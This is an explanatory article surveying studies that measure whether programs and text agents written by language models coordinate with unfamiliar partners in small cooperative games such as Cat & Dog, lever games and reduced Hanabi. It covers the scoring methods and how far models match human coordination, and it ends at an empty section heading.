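# Testing cooperation between programs written by language models in multi-agent games

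## How a language model's program becomes a player, and how cooperation is scored

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can play a game by choosing every move itself or by writing a program that chooses the moves without further help from the model. Researchers now put these programs into games together and measure whether they cooperate. The programs may come from different models or from the same model asked twice. They may have to pass each other in a narrow tunnel, cook in a shared kitchen or live off the same forest, usually without having agreed on anything beforehand.

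The question matters in practice because language models already write control code for robots, and AI assistants act for separate users on shared online services. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data service that slows down for everyone when total demand gets too high. Each assistant can limit its requests or take as much as it can. The assistants don't know each other, can't negotiate, and act too fast for a person to approve each request. A person can instead approve the rule an assistant follows, and a generated program is such a rule in a form that people can read and run.

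### From the rules to a running program

The basic procedure varies little. The researcher describes the game in text, including the actions and rewards, and specifies which function the model must write, what data the function will receive each turn, and what it must return. The model replies with code, and a script checks that the code runs. During the game, the simulator calls the function whenever the player has to act, without querying the model again.

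In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), the function is called "act". It receives a list of what the player can currently observe and a memory that starts empty and that the other player cannot read. It returns an action and the updated memory. The prompt shows a sample observation and the exact spelling of every legal action, because an illegal action ends the game at once with a penalty. The model writes one such function for each of the two players in a single reply.

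Willis and colleagues have a model describe a strategy in plain words, then call the same model again to turn the description into a Python function that serves as the player. The function receives the player's own past actions and payoffs, and the number of opponents who cooperated in each round, but not which ones. One typical program, which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote when asked for an altruistic strategy, cooperates in the first round. In later rounds, it always cooperates if at least half of its opponents cooperated in the previous round. Otherwise, it cooperates with probability 0.7 if at least a quarter did, 0.4 if at least a tenth did, and 0.25 if fewer did.

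In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) scans the model's code for dangerous operations, such as file or network access, then runs it for 50 steps to catch crashes. If either check fails, the error message goes back to the model, which gets up to three attempts. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) describes a similar loop with a separate debugging module. These checks don't catch bad play, and Willis and colleagues deliberately keep programs that run but have faulty strategic logic, because they want to measure what the model produces rather than what a researcher would select.

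The interface also affects how hard the task is. Gallego's programs receive the full state of the map and a library of helper functions, including one that finds the shortest path. Hayler and colleagues give each program only what a player in its role could observe.

### Why researchers use code

The alternative is a text agent, which reads the rules, its role and everything that has happened so far, replies with one move, and gets a new prompt at its next turn. A code agent commits in advance to a rule for every position it might meet, but a text agent's strategy is never written down. To find out what a text agent does in a given position, Hayler and colleagues prompted it with that position 100 times and counted the answers.

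Cost is the most obvious reason to prefer code. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete programs for 16 one-player text games. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while having GPT-5.2 choose the moves at two levels of reasoning effort cost about $640. The programs also earned a slightly higher average reward, 0.870 against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high effort. However, writing them took an average of 89 rounds of revision. Lou and colleagues limited this test to one-player games because a complete program for a two-player game is much harder to write.

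Using programs saves more model calls as the group grows. Willis and colleagues run games of up to 256 players over 20 rounds and repeat each mix of players 200 times. Text agents would need about a million model calls for one mix at the largest size (256 players × 20 rounds × 200 repeats). With programs, the entire study needs roughly 18,000 calls, two for each of its 9,216 strategies.

Researchers also value being able to inspect a program before anyone uses it. Willis and colleagues point out that developers can read, test and reject a dangerous algorithm. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) lists interpretability and modularity as advantages of code, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) contrasts code with neural networks, which lack such readable structure. Nobody reads thousands of programs line by line, but testing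 a program takes little compute, and in a small enough game one can run it against every history its opponents could produce.

The last reason for using code is that it separates strategy from reading the game at each move. A text agent can lose because it misread the position, and such a loss reveals little about its intentions or planning. Lou and colleagues report that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a public chess competition came from illegal moves. Willis and colleagues cite evidence that language models can fail to notice even an opponent who mirrors their moves. A correctly written program counts the opponent's moves accurately every time. The separation is only partial, since a coding mistake can still look like a strategic choice. Writing the strategy in words before coding it is meant to reduce that problem.

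One drawback of using code is that a generated program can respond to its partner during a game only in ways its author wrote into it. Hayler and colleagues also had the impression that code agents fall back on brittle, arbitrary conventions more readily than text agents do, but they call this a qualitative observation and do not treat the two settings as directly comparable.

### How the experiments differ

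Some experiments use the model's first working program, while others let the model revise it. Gallego plays each version, returns its code and results to the model, and asks for a better one, repeating this three times. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents, which can run and rewrite their own programs for up to two hours. In both cases, the feedback comes from games between copies of the same program, or between programs written together for different roles. This feedback can be misleading, because a private convention that no separately written program would follow can score as well as a sensible plan.

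The choice of partner matters at least as much. The partner can be a copy of the program, a program from another run of the same model, a program from a different model, or a bot built to play like a person.

| Experiment | How the program comes about | Who plays in the scored games |
|---|---|---|
| Hayler and colleagues | One reply, no revision | The partner role from the same reply; another run; another model |
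| Chirra and colleagues | Up to two hours of testing and rewriting | The same program; another run; another model; human-like bots |
| Gallego | A first version and three revisions | Ten copies of one program |
| Willis and colleagues | A strategy in words, then one translation into code | Groups of 4 to 256 different programs |

In all four experiments, a program learns about its partners only through play, whereas in others each program receives its partner's source code before the game begins.

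### Common-interest games and social dilemmas

In a common-interest game all players receive the same reward, so nobody can gain at another's expense. The difficulty is settling on one of several plans that are equally good but incompatible. Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two driverless Waymo cars that meet at a narrow passage, where each holds back to let the other through. Either car could have gone first, but they had no way to agree on which one would.

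A social dilemma adds a conflict of interest, because each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. Two types recur in these experiments.

A public good, such as a flood wall for a street, benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, each contribution doubles in value and the players split the proceeds equally. With six players, someone who contributes one unit gets back only a third of a unit from it, so a player always ends up with more by keeping the unit. Yet each player ends the round with two units if everybody contributes, and with one if nobody does.

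A common-pool resource is a shared stock that each user depletes for the others, such as a forest open to several loggers. Each logger gains by cutting more today, but the forest regrows only from what is left standing. Willis and colleagues also cite an internet example, in which programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went down. Users of a common-pool resource are tempted to take too much, whereas people sharing a public good are tempted to give too little. What players take in one round also affects how much is available in later rounds. In Willis and colleagues' version of the game, a single round in which everyone takes heavily from a full stock destroys it permanently.

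The measure of cooperation depends on the type of game. In a common-interest game, the shared reward already measures cooperation. In a social dilemma, researchers add up all players' rewards to get the group's welfare, often rescaled between the worst and best possible totals. A program's own reward is a poor measure of cooperation because it can rise while the group's welfare falls.

The choice of partner also changes what a dilemma tests. When ten copies of one program play together, as in Gallego's experiments, the program can exploit or harm only copies of itself. Such a test can show whether a model can organise a group, but it is much weaker evidence of how the program would treat strangers.

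### Self-play, cross-play and the lever game

Two scores run through most of the work on common-interest games. Take a game with two roles, and write A₁ and A₂ for the functions that program A uses in role 1 and role 2. Let J(A₁, B₂) be the average total reward when A plays role 1 and B plays role 2. Then

SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

Self-play (SP) is a program's score when it plays both roles. Cross-play (XP) is the score when two independently written programs play together, averaged over both ways of assigning the roles. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) arranges the results for S programs in a grid, with one row for each program in role 1 and one column for each program in role 2. Average self-play is the mean of the S diagonal cells, and average cross-play is the mean of the other S × (S − 1) cells.

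Suppose two players each pick one of two levers. They earn a reward of 10 if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. Programs A and B always pick left, and program C always picks right.

| Role 1 / Role 2 | A (left) | B (left) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (left) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B (left) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C (right) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Self-play averages (10 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 10. Of the six ordered pairs of different programs, only A with B and B with A succeed, so cross-play averages 20 / 6, or about 3.3. The gap of 6.7 points is the usual sign that programs rely on arbitrary conventions. Each program's plan works perfectly with a copy of itself, but not with every other program.

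The example also shows that average cross-play is a rough score when there are few programs. With three programs that each always pick one lever, it can only be 10 or 3.3. One odd program also has a large effect on the average, since C is in four of the six pairs. Wolski and colleagues warn about both problems, noting that cross-play scores tend to cluster around a few separate values and that pairing every program with every other produces results that are not independent. One remedy is to use each program in only one pair, as Hayler and colleagues do when they compare runs of the same model, but with six programs per model this leaves only three pairs.

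Hayler and colleagues report how often coordination fails outright as well as the average payoff, because the average can hide these failures. They describe pairs of strategies that earn 10 in 80% of games and nothing in the rest. These have the same average as a safe plan that earns 8 every time.

The lever game comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the problem of cooperating with a partner one has never met. Designers may agree in advance on a general method for building players, but not on what the players will do in a particular game. The paper's version of the game has ten levers. If all of them pay 1 point and nothing tells them apart, two strangers can only guess, and earn 0.1 points on average. If one lever pays 0.9 instead, both strangers should choose it, although it pays less, because it is the only one that stands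 out.

Players trained by self-play instead settle on one of the levers worth 1 point, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment they failed entirely when paired with players from other training runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a more physical example, in which robots learn in self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Chance determines which side they learn, so they will crash half the time when they meet robots from another run.

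Hu and colleagues assume that the levers have no labels, but a language model writing a program sees "left" and "right" in some order and may choose left simply because it comes first. This helps the models coordinate if the others do the same, but otherwise it is one more arbitrary convention.

The strength of a cross-play test depends on the partner. Inter-seed cross-play pairs programs from separate runs of the same model and method. A "seed" is the number that sets the random choices in a training run; for a code agent, the equivalent is one complete generation of a program. Inter-model cross-play pairs programs by different models, and some experiments go further by adding bots that play like people. The meaning of "self-play" also varies between experiments. For text agents, it means two separate instances of one model, each with its own role, and these can disagree in a way that two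 functions from one reply need not. Willis and colleagues use the term for groups of different programs by one model, which is closer to inter-seed cross-play.

### Why agreement between runs is not enough

Chirra and colleagues call high inter-seed cross-play a necessary but not sufficient condition for playing well with unfamiliar partners. The claim that it is necessary is easy to accept, because another run of the same model is also an unfamiliar partner, and usually a fairly easy one to cooperate with, since it shares the model's training and tendencies. If a method's own runs cooperate poorly with each other, the method cannot be relied on with partners in general.

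The condition is not sufficient because those same shared habits can produce agreement on something arbitrary. If one model always picks the left lever, its runs score a perfect 10 with each other but 0 with a model that always picks the right.

A model's programs can cooperate well with each other but poorly with programs by other models. In Cat & Dog, a small game that Hayler and colleagues use, one player sees an animal and can signal with a light, and the other guesses which animal it is. A correct guess scores 10 and a wrong one scores −10. Programs by Gemini 3 Pro averaged 10 in self-play and 10 with programs from separate runs of the same model, but −1.63 with programs by other models. Programs by GPT-5.2 averaged 9.54 across separate runs and −3.03 with programs by other models. The averages across runs come from only three pairs each, so their exact values deserve little weight,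 but drops of more than ten points are hard to explain by chance alone.

The same thing happens without language models. Chirra and colleagues tested neural networks on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own. One training method rewards randomness to discourage arbitrary conventions. Networks trained this way scored 24.43 when paired with networks from separate training runs, but 11.64 with bots trained on records of human games and 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions human players use.

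Wolski and colleagues found some evidence that inter-seed cross-play does predict how players fare when different teams implement the same method. They built 22 variants of Other-Play, the method from Hu and colleagues' paper, by changing technical details of the training. They dropped the 11 that played badly even in self-play and tested the rest on Yokai, a cooperative memory game. Players scored 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, a difference well within the margin of error. In that case, inter-seed cross-play was a good stand-in for testing across implementations. But every player used the same method on the same game. Two language models from different companies differ by much more than a few training settings, and the Cat & Dog scores suggest that the result does not carry over to them.

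Chirra and colleagues note that even a varied set of test partners may not resemble the ones a program is likely to meet in practice. So, besides programs by other coding agents, they test only with bots that learned from human games or follow human conventions.

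## Nine small coordination games that isolate one difficulty each

When two players do badly in a complicated game, it is hard to tell why. In Hanabi, for example, they may have planned poorly, forgotten an earlier hint, or read a hint differently from how their partner meant it. Hayler and colleagues therefore use nine two-player common-interest games, each so small that a failure has few possible causes. They regard good scores on these games as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating in the real world.

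| Game | What the players do | Difficulty it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | One player sees an animal and the other has to name it | Taking a safe option when no shared signal exists |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Ten rounds of a similar game, with coloured levers for animals and shapes for signals | Forming a convention during play |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | The same, but the sender presses buttons without seeing which shape each one displays | Forming a convention when the order of the labels is no help |
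| Tiny Hanabi | The first player's move can reveal a hidden card to the second | Recognising the one best signalling plan |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with payoffs that make two plans equally good | Choosing between two rival plans and a safe one |
| Narrow Tunnel | Players at opposite ends swap places, passing a tile that holds only one of them | Tie-breaking |
| Brittle Bridge | Both cross a bridge that collapses if they share it for more than one turn in a row | Splitting into a leader and a follower |
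| Permuted Levers | Both pick one of five levers for ten rounds, each seeing the levers in a private order | Converging on one choice without common labels |
| Matrix Game | One picks a row and the other a column of an 11 × 11 grid in which eleven cells pay 1 | Finding the option that stands out |

The payoffs in the Matrix Game don't single out a best choice, so players succeed only if they share an arbitrary habit. The other games are built to expose such habits, so Hayler and colleagues leave the Matrix Game out of their main analysis and report its scores separately.

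### Cat & Dog step by step

Alice sees a cat or a dog, and a wall hides it from Bob. She can end the game at once for a reward of 1, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, switch on a light that Bob can see, or leave the light off. Using the light carries no penalty. Bob then either stops for a reward of 0.5 or guesses the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. The two players share every reward.

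In one signalling convention, "light on" means cat, and in the other it means dog. The players earn 10 every time if they use the same convention and lose 10 every time if they use opposite ones. Removing the wall earns −5 + 10 = 5 with any partner who names the animal once it is visible.

Suppose Alice signals, Bob always guesses, and p is the probability that he reads the light the way she means it. The expected reward is

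10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This equals 5 when p = 0.75, so signalling beats the safe choice only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob shares her convention. If each convention is equally likely, p is 0.5 and signalling earns 0 on average, less than ending the game at once. A more cautious Bob weakens the case for signalling further, because if he stops whenever he sees only a light, every signal earns 0.5.

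The game comes from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), which used it to compare ways of training players. As in the lever game, players trained by self-play settled on one convention or the other and failed with about half of their partners. The paper's method trains a player to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random. Under that assumption the light carries no information, so these players removed the wall and earned 5 both with themselves and with strangers. Hayler and colleagues treat removing the wall as the right answer for two players who have never met.

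### Five models, one attempt each

The code agents were Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each wrote six programs per game. The prompt told each model that its program would play with programs written independently, possibly by other models, and named incompatible conventions and arbitrary role assignments as common causes of failure. Each pair of programs played 100 games.

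The table shows averages over the five models. A game counts as a "failure" if its final score is at or below a threshold, which is 0 in most games, 49.5 in the two Ad-Hoc games, and −20 in the tunnel and bridge games, where players lose a point per turn.

| Game | Safe score | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | Inter-model cross-play | Failures between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 51% |
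| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 | 39% |
| Ad-Hoc, permuted signals | 50 | 73.40 | 54.76 | 51.21 | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 3% |
| Narrow Tunnel | – | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 | 17% |
| Brittle Bridge | – | −184.61 | −86.34 | −146.85 | 18% |
| Permuted Levers | – | 4.58 | 6.10 | 5.49 | 12% |
| Matrix Game | – | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 7% |

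Five of the games have a safe option. In three of them (Cat & Dog, Ad-Hoc Conventions and Tiny Hanabi), pairs of programs written by different models earned less on average than they would have by always playing safe. In the game with permuted signals, they earned about the same as they would have by playing safe. Tiny Hanabi Fixed was the only game where trying to signal earned them clearly more.

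In Cat & Dog, even programs written by the same model often disagreed. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.17 in self-play but −7.50 when programs from separate runs were paired. These scores are consistent with one of the six programs removing the wall, the other five signalling, and the signalling programs that met each other using opposite conventions. Each model had only three pairs, so the difference between Grok's 3.33 and DeepSeek's −3.33 is just one more pair that happened to agree.

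Contrary to the usual pattern, programs did worse in self-play than with strangers in Brittle Bridge and Permuted Levers. A collapse in Brittle Bridge loses 1,000 points, so the averages for that game mostly reflect how often the bridge collapsed. Many of the collapses came from programs that could not cross even in self-play. DeepSeek's programs averaged −598. One of them chose as leader the player whose past moves came first alphabetically, but this rule cannot pick one while both players have made the same moves.

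In Permuted Levers, two players who both copy their partner's last choice will swap levers forever, so one has to stay put while the other follows. Two players running the same rule are probably more likely to get stuck this way. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored 2.27 out of 10 in self-play and 9.18 with programs from its other runs. Self-play usually overstates how well a program cooperates, but here it gave low scores to usable programs.

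### How sensible rules collide

The programs rarely chose at random. Most followed a rule that was described as the obvious one in the model's written reasoning, but coordination was difficult because there were several obvious rules.

In Cat & Dog, many programs put the animals and the light's two states in order, then paired them in that order. Some placed cat before dog and "on" before "off", so light on meant cat. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with off as 0 and on as 1, so light off meant cat. The first ordering isn't consistently alphabetical, since "off" comes before "on" in a dictionary. Hayler and colleagues add that alphabetical order depends on the language of the prompt. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

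In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the programs used three different rules for what square and circle meant. Grok 4.1 Fast matched the labels in the order the prompt listed them, so square meant blue because both came first. Gemini 3 Pro matched them in alphabetical order, so circle meant blue. DeepSeek V3.2 used the first round to reveal the correct lever, and after that square meant "same lever as last time" and circle meant "the other one". Grok's and Gemini's programs each scored a perfect 100 in self-play and across runs of the same model, but averaged 9.64 and −5.92, respectively, with other models.

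These losses were avoidable, because the game lasts ten rounds and the players learn the result of each. If Alice keeps her rule and Bob reverses his after a wrong guess, they lose 10 once, gain 10 nine times and finish with 80. But most of these programs fixed their convention before the first round and had no code to detect that the partner used a different one.

In the permuted version, Alice presses a button marked "apple" or "banana" and Bob sees a square or a circle. Neither knows which button produces which shape, so they can't use the shortcut of sorting the labels, and Bob has to learn what each shape means. Although this is meant to be the harder game, average scores for pairs of programs from different models were twice as high as in the plain version, most likely because the programs had to include some learning. The programs still learned in different ways. In Gemini's, Alice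 signals the correct lever from the start, while Bob sits out one round and then works out the code from the result. In Grok's, Alice spends two rounds pressing the buttons in alphabetical order regardless of which lever is correct, so a Bob written to learn from Gemini's Alice will draw the wrong conclusions from Grok's.

In Narrow Tunnel, a program can follow the rule "left goes first" or "right goes first", and the models wrote programs of both kinds. Two programs with different rules fail together whichever end each one takes, because either both players enter the narrow tile and block each other or both wait. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged −5 in self-play and −68.33 across runs. The second figure is the average that one smooth crossing and two 100-turn standstills would give.

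### When the wording helps and when it hurts

The names in a game's description can supply an answer that the payoffs do not.

Tiny Hanabi Fixed is the clearest case of this helping. Each player holds card 1 or 2. The first player picks A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before replying. Two signalling plans earn 10 every time. The first player can play A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. Playing B is safe and earns 8. The game has the same structure as Cat & Dog, and traditional learning methods, which ignore names, settle on B. The language models nearly all matched A with 1 and C with 2, so they earned 9.53 with programs by other models. GPT-5.2 also hedged in some of its reasoning. In one program, the first player always chooses B, but the second can still decode A and C from a partner that signals.

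In the original Tiny Hanabi, the same habit of following alphabetical order lowers scores. The payoffs allow only one perfect plan, in which the first player chooses A for card 2 and C for card 1. If the first player chooses C while holding card 2 and the second holds card 1, the pair gets nothing whatever the second player does. A program that reasons from the payoffs will find this plan, and so will a partner that does the same. But the plan goes against alphabetical order, and some programs followed the alphabet instead. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one that used A for card 1 and B for card 2, and described this as natural and easy to remember. That choice earns 9 on average in self-play, but programs from the model's separate runs averaged only 2.64 when paired with each other.

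Hayler and colleagues built two further games to test this conflict directly. In the Semantic Selection game, both players choose a lever. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than any other, and a different lever is labelled "big red arrow". The players could coordinate on either one. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. In the Semantic Convention game, matching A with 1, B with 2 and so on pays 1, and a scrambled matching pays 1.01. Claude chose the alphabetical matching in three of six runs. The extra 0.01 barely changes the payoff, but it gives players a second reasonable way to choose, which makes agreement less likely.

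Reasoning from a description can also help agents find a plan that requires both players to change what they do. In the Trampoline-Tiger game, Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice knows which. She can jump, and Bob sees whether she does before he decides whether to pull. Jumping makes sense only if the lever releases a trampoline, so if Alice jumps, Bob can infer that he should pull. Learning methods that adjust each player separately tend to get stuck with Alice never jumping and Bob never pulling, because neither gains by changing alone. Several of the code agents found the right plan just by thinking through both roles.

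### Text agents in the same games

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 played all nine games as text agents, each paired with another instance of the same model. Both had high failure rates in every game except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. In Cat & Dog, Grok averaged −0.75 and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50.

The written reasoning from one failed game of Cat & Dog shows how this happens. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither mapping was better and that removing the wall was safe. It still used the light, with "on" for cat, reasoning that two rational players would try for the full 10. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought "on" naturally meant dog and did not consider stopping.

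When prompted repeatedly with the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall when playing Alice and, when playing Bob, stopped if they saw only a light. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy. Knowing this could have helped a model with a settled idea of what the light means, but GPT-5.2 had none and always switched the light on instead.

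Text agents did clearly better in Hint-Guess. Each player holds cards marked with a number and a letter, and both hands are visible. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one card from its own hand as a clue. Some clues work by resemblance, while others require the guesser to infer what the hinter would otherwise have done. For example, if the guesser holds 1A and 2B and the hinter holds 1A and 3C, the hinter would show 1A to indicate 1A, so showing 3C must mean 2B.

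People average 0.75 out of 1 in this game, and text agents matched them. In a further test with four models, the hinters always chose the clue a person would choose in three types of situation, and did so 94% of the time in the type that combined resemblance with exclusion. The code agents performed poorly, and none of their programs used this kind of inference. One program, by GPT-5.4, removes duplicates from both hands, sorts them, and matches cards by position, so that the second card in one list stands for the second card in the other. This scheme is efficient if both players use it, but it confuses a partner who doesn't. Text agents occasionally matched cards by position too. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed 1C to indicate 1C, but Grok 4.1 Fast used sorted positions and guessed 2A.

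Results like these gave Hayler and colleagues the impression that code agents are more brittle, but they warn against comparing the two settings directly, and their own scores support that warning. For both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, programs from separate runs scored higher together than two text agents did in seven of the nine games, though often only slightly. The evidence in favour of text agents comes from Hint-Guess and from games between different models. In a Cat & Dog test with four models, some of them newer, text agents averaged about 2.9 with other models, which is better than the code agents' −0.51 but still below 5.

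Results from a reduced version of Hanabi, with three colours and three ranks, suggest that the Cat & Dog problem carries over to larger games. The text agents fell well short of the 7.7 out of 9 that a trained neural network reaches. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1" to point out a new card that GPT-5.2 could play, but the hint also covered an older 1 that was now useless. GPT-5.2 assumed a partner would never hint at a useless card, played the older card, and lost the pair's only life. Many experienced Hanabi players follow that rule, but these two agents had never agreed on it.

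### Coordination-friendly definitions

Since designers may agree on a general method in advance, Hayler and colleagues add a written statement of a shared principle to every player's prompt. They call this text a coordination-friendly definition. Their hand-written version rules out any plan that relies on a signal that an equivalent signal could replace, or on roles that the two players could swap.

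In Cat & Dog, this led both text agents to remove the wall every time, earning exactly 5 and never failing. Among code agents, cross-play scores between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. But success here is a weak test of the definition, because the game is close to a textbook case of what the definition forbids. Half of the benefit also needs no agreement, since Alice can remove the wall and get 5 with any sensible Bob.

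Results in the other games were uneven. For text agents, the definition lowered the failure rate in six of nine games with Grok 4.1 Fast and in five with GPT-5.2. For code agents, Hayler and colleagues report that it narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play only in Cat & Dog and the Semantic Selection game. The definition changed the programs, but they rarely covered the unusual situations where coordination broke down.

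The definition also makes agents too cautious. Without it, Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent averaged 95.80 in Ad-Hoc Conventions by forming a convention as it played. With it, the agent revealed the lever in every round and scored 50. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where code agents had done well by using alphabetical order, the inter-model cross-play score dropped from 9.53 to 7.10, below the safe score. Both conventions are arbitrary, and the definition makes no exception for arbitrary conventions that all players happen to share or can learn in time.

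In Brittle Bridge, caution improved Grok's average as a text agent from about −150 to −16 because the bridge stopped collapsing. But the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30%, because each player now waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues prefer this kind of failure to the overconfident kind, and for two cars at a narrow passage they are surely right.

They also had models search for a better definition. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the wording, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge. A second model, acting as critic, then checked each half of a program on its own against the current definition and rewrote it where necessary. The search scored definitions by inter-seed cross-play. A new definition first had to outscore the one it came from in a quick test on one of the two games. It then went through a full test on both, and the search kept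 every definition that no rival outscored on both games.

After 20 rounds, the search produced a single sentence about a third as long as the hand-written text. By this rule, players should prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have, and avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Players consider how bad the outcome would be if the partner interpreted an action differently, and don't have to decide whether a convention is arbitrary, as the hand-written version requires.

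The new definition worked better than the hand-written one when Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent, even though the search had used only programs. It also modestly improved cross-play between different models. When Hayler and colleagues tried it on other models, it did not improve cross-play between runs of the same model, and neither definition helped text agents in the small version of Hanabi. There were only two training games, which is very few for a principle meant to be general.

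Examples of good play worked less well than the hand-written definition. Hayler and colleagues gave text agents worked examples from three other games and then tested them on Cat & Dog. Several pairs of models scored below 5, whereas every pair scored exactly 5 with the hand-written definition. Each pair played only five games, enough to show that examples are unreliable but too few to show whether they help at all.

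### Newer models and more reasoning

Hayler and colleagues tested whether more capable text agents would recognize the problem in Cat & Dog and take the safe option, and got mixed results. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because with longer reasoning it more often concluded that both players shared a convention. Hayler and colleagues report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort are too close together, given their margins of error, to show a trend.

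Three newer models moved in the opposite direction. This is how often each removed the wall as Alice:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning made a large difference to Claude Opus 5 but little to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro relied on its light convention, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is what it would earn by always removing the wall. Some reasoning seems to be necessary, since the two small models that had played Cat & Dog correctly played it much worse with reasoning switched off.

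These results are for text agents choosing a single move. The code agents in these experiments were older models that wrote their programs in one pass. Chirra and colleagues later found that newer models that test and revise their programs coordinate well in much larger games.

### Text agents that coordinate as well as people

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It tested more than 20 models as text agents on 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had earlier put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options in one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Participants either pick an option for themselves, guess what a partner picked, or try to match a partner who is also trying to match them. Each model answered every question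 90 times, with the options in three different random orders.

The score measures how often two randomly chosen participants give the same answer. If n participants choose among m options, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the numbers choosing each one, then

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

NCI = m × CI

The coordination index (CI) is the chance that two participants match. The normalised index (NCI) multiplies it by the number of options, m, so random choice scores about 1 and complete agreement scores m.

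When trying to coordinate, people scored 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions, while a group of Llama models scored 2.24 and a group of Qwen models 1.92. On the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, Llama 2.50 and Qwen 2.14. Each model group came from a single family, which makes agreement easier. When Aharon and colleagues mixed seven models from three families, the models stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people were clearly ahead on the Nottingham questions.

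Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people converged on Florida, while models tended to take whichever option came first. Taking the first option works only if both players see the options in the same order, and here the order varied. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime. More reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model by OpenAI. It wrote longer explanations but often still chose the first option.

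The models did better when the prompt said that they and their partner were from Nottingham. They then chose Saturday night almost every time, and their average score matched or exceeded that of people. The gain may come partly from another change in the prompt, which described the partner as a person instead of another language model. Without such information, the models coordinate poorly with people. Pooling GPT-oss-120B's answers with human answers lowered the Nottingham coordination score by 0.87 compared with human answers alone.

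Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with some conflict of interest. Two players each assign every numbered disk on a board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human choices, behaved much like a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. The players' combined payoff was about 61 when one of them was a language model, compared with 51 when both were people.

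The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because their tasks reward different things. The options in the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions have everyday meanings, and the board game offers distance as a cue. Cat & Dog has no such cue, so the right response is to notice this and give up some reward for certainty. The code agents did best in the Matrix Game and Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the two games in Hayler and colleagues' set that most resemble the multiple-choice questions.

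The standard of success also differs. A mismatch on a multiple-choice question earns nothing, so any agreement above chance is a gain, and human performance is the benchmark. With five options, the human score of 2.18 means two people match about 44% of the time. In Cat & Dog, where the penalty for a mismatch is 10 points, a pair that matched that often would lose an average of 1.2 points per game.

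## Overcooked V2 and Yokai: programs that are tested and revised before meeting a stranger

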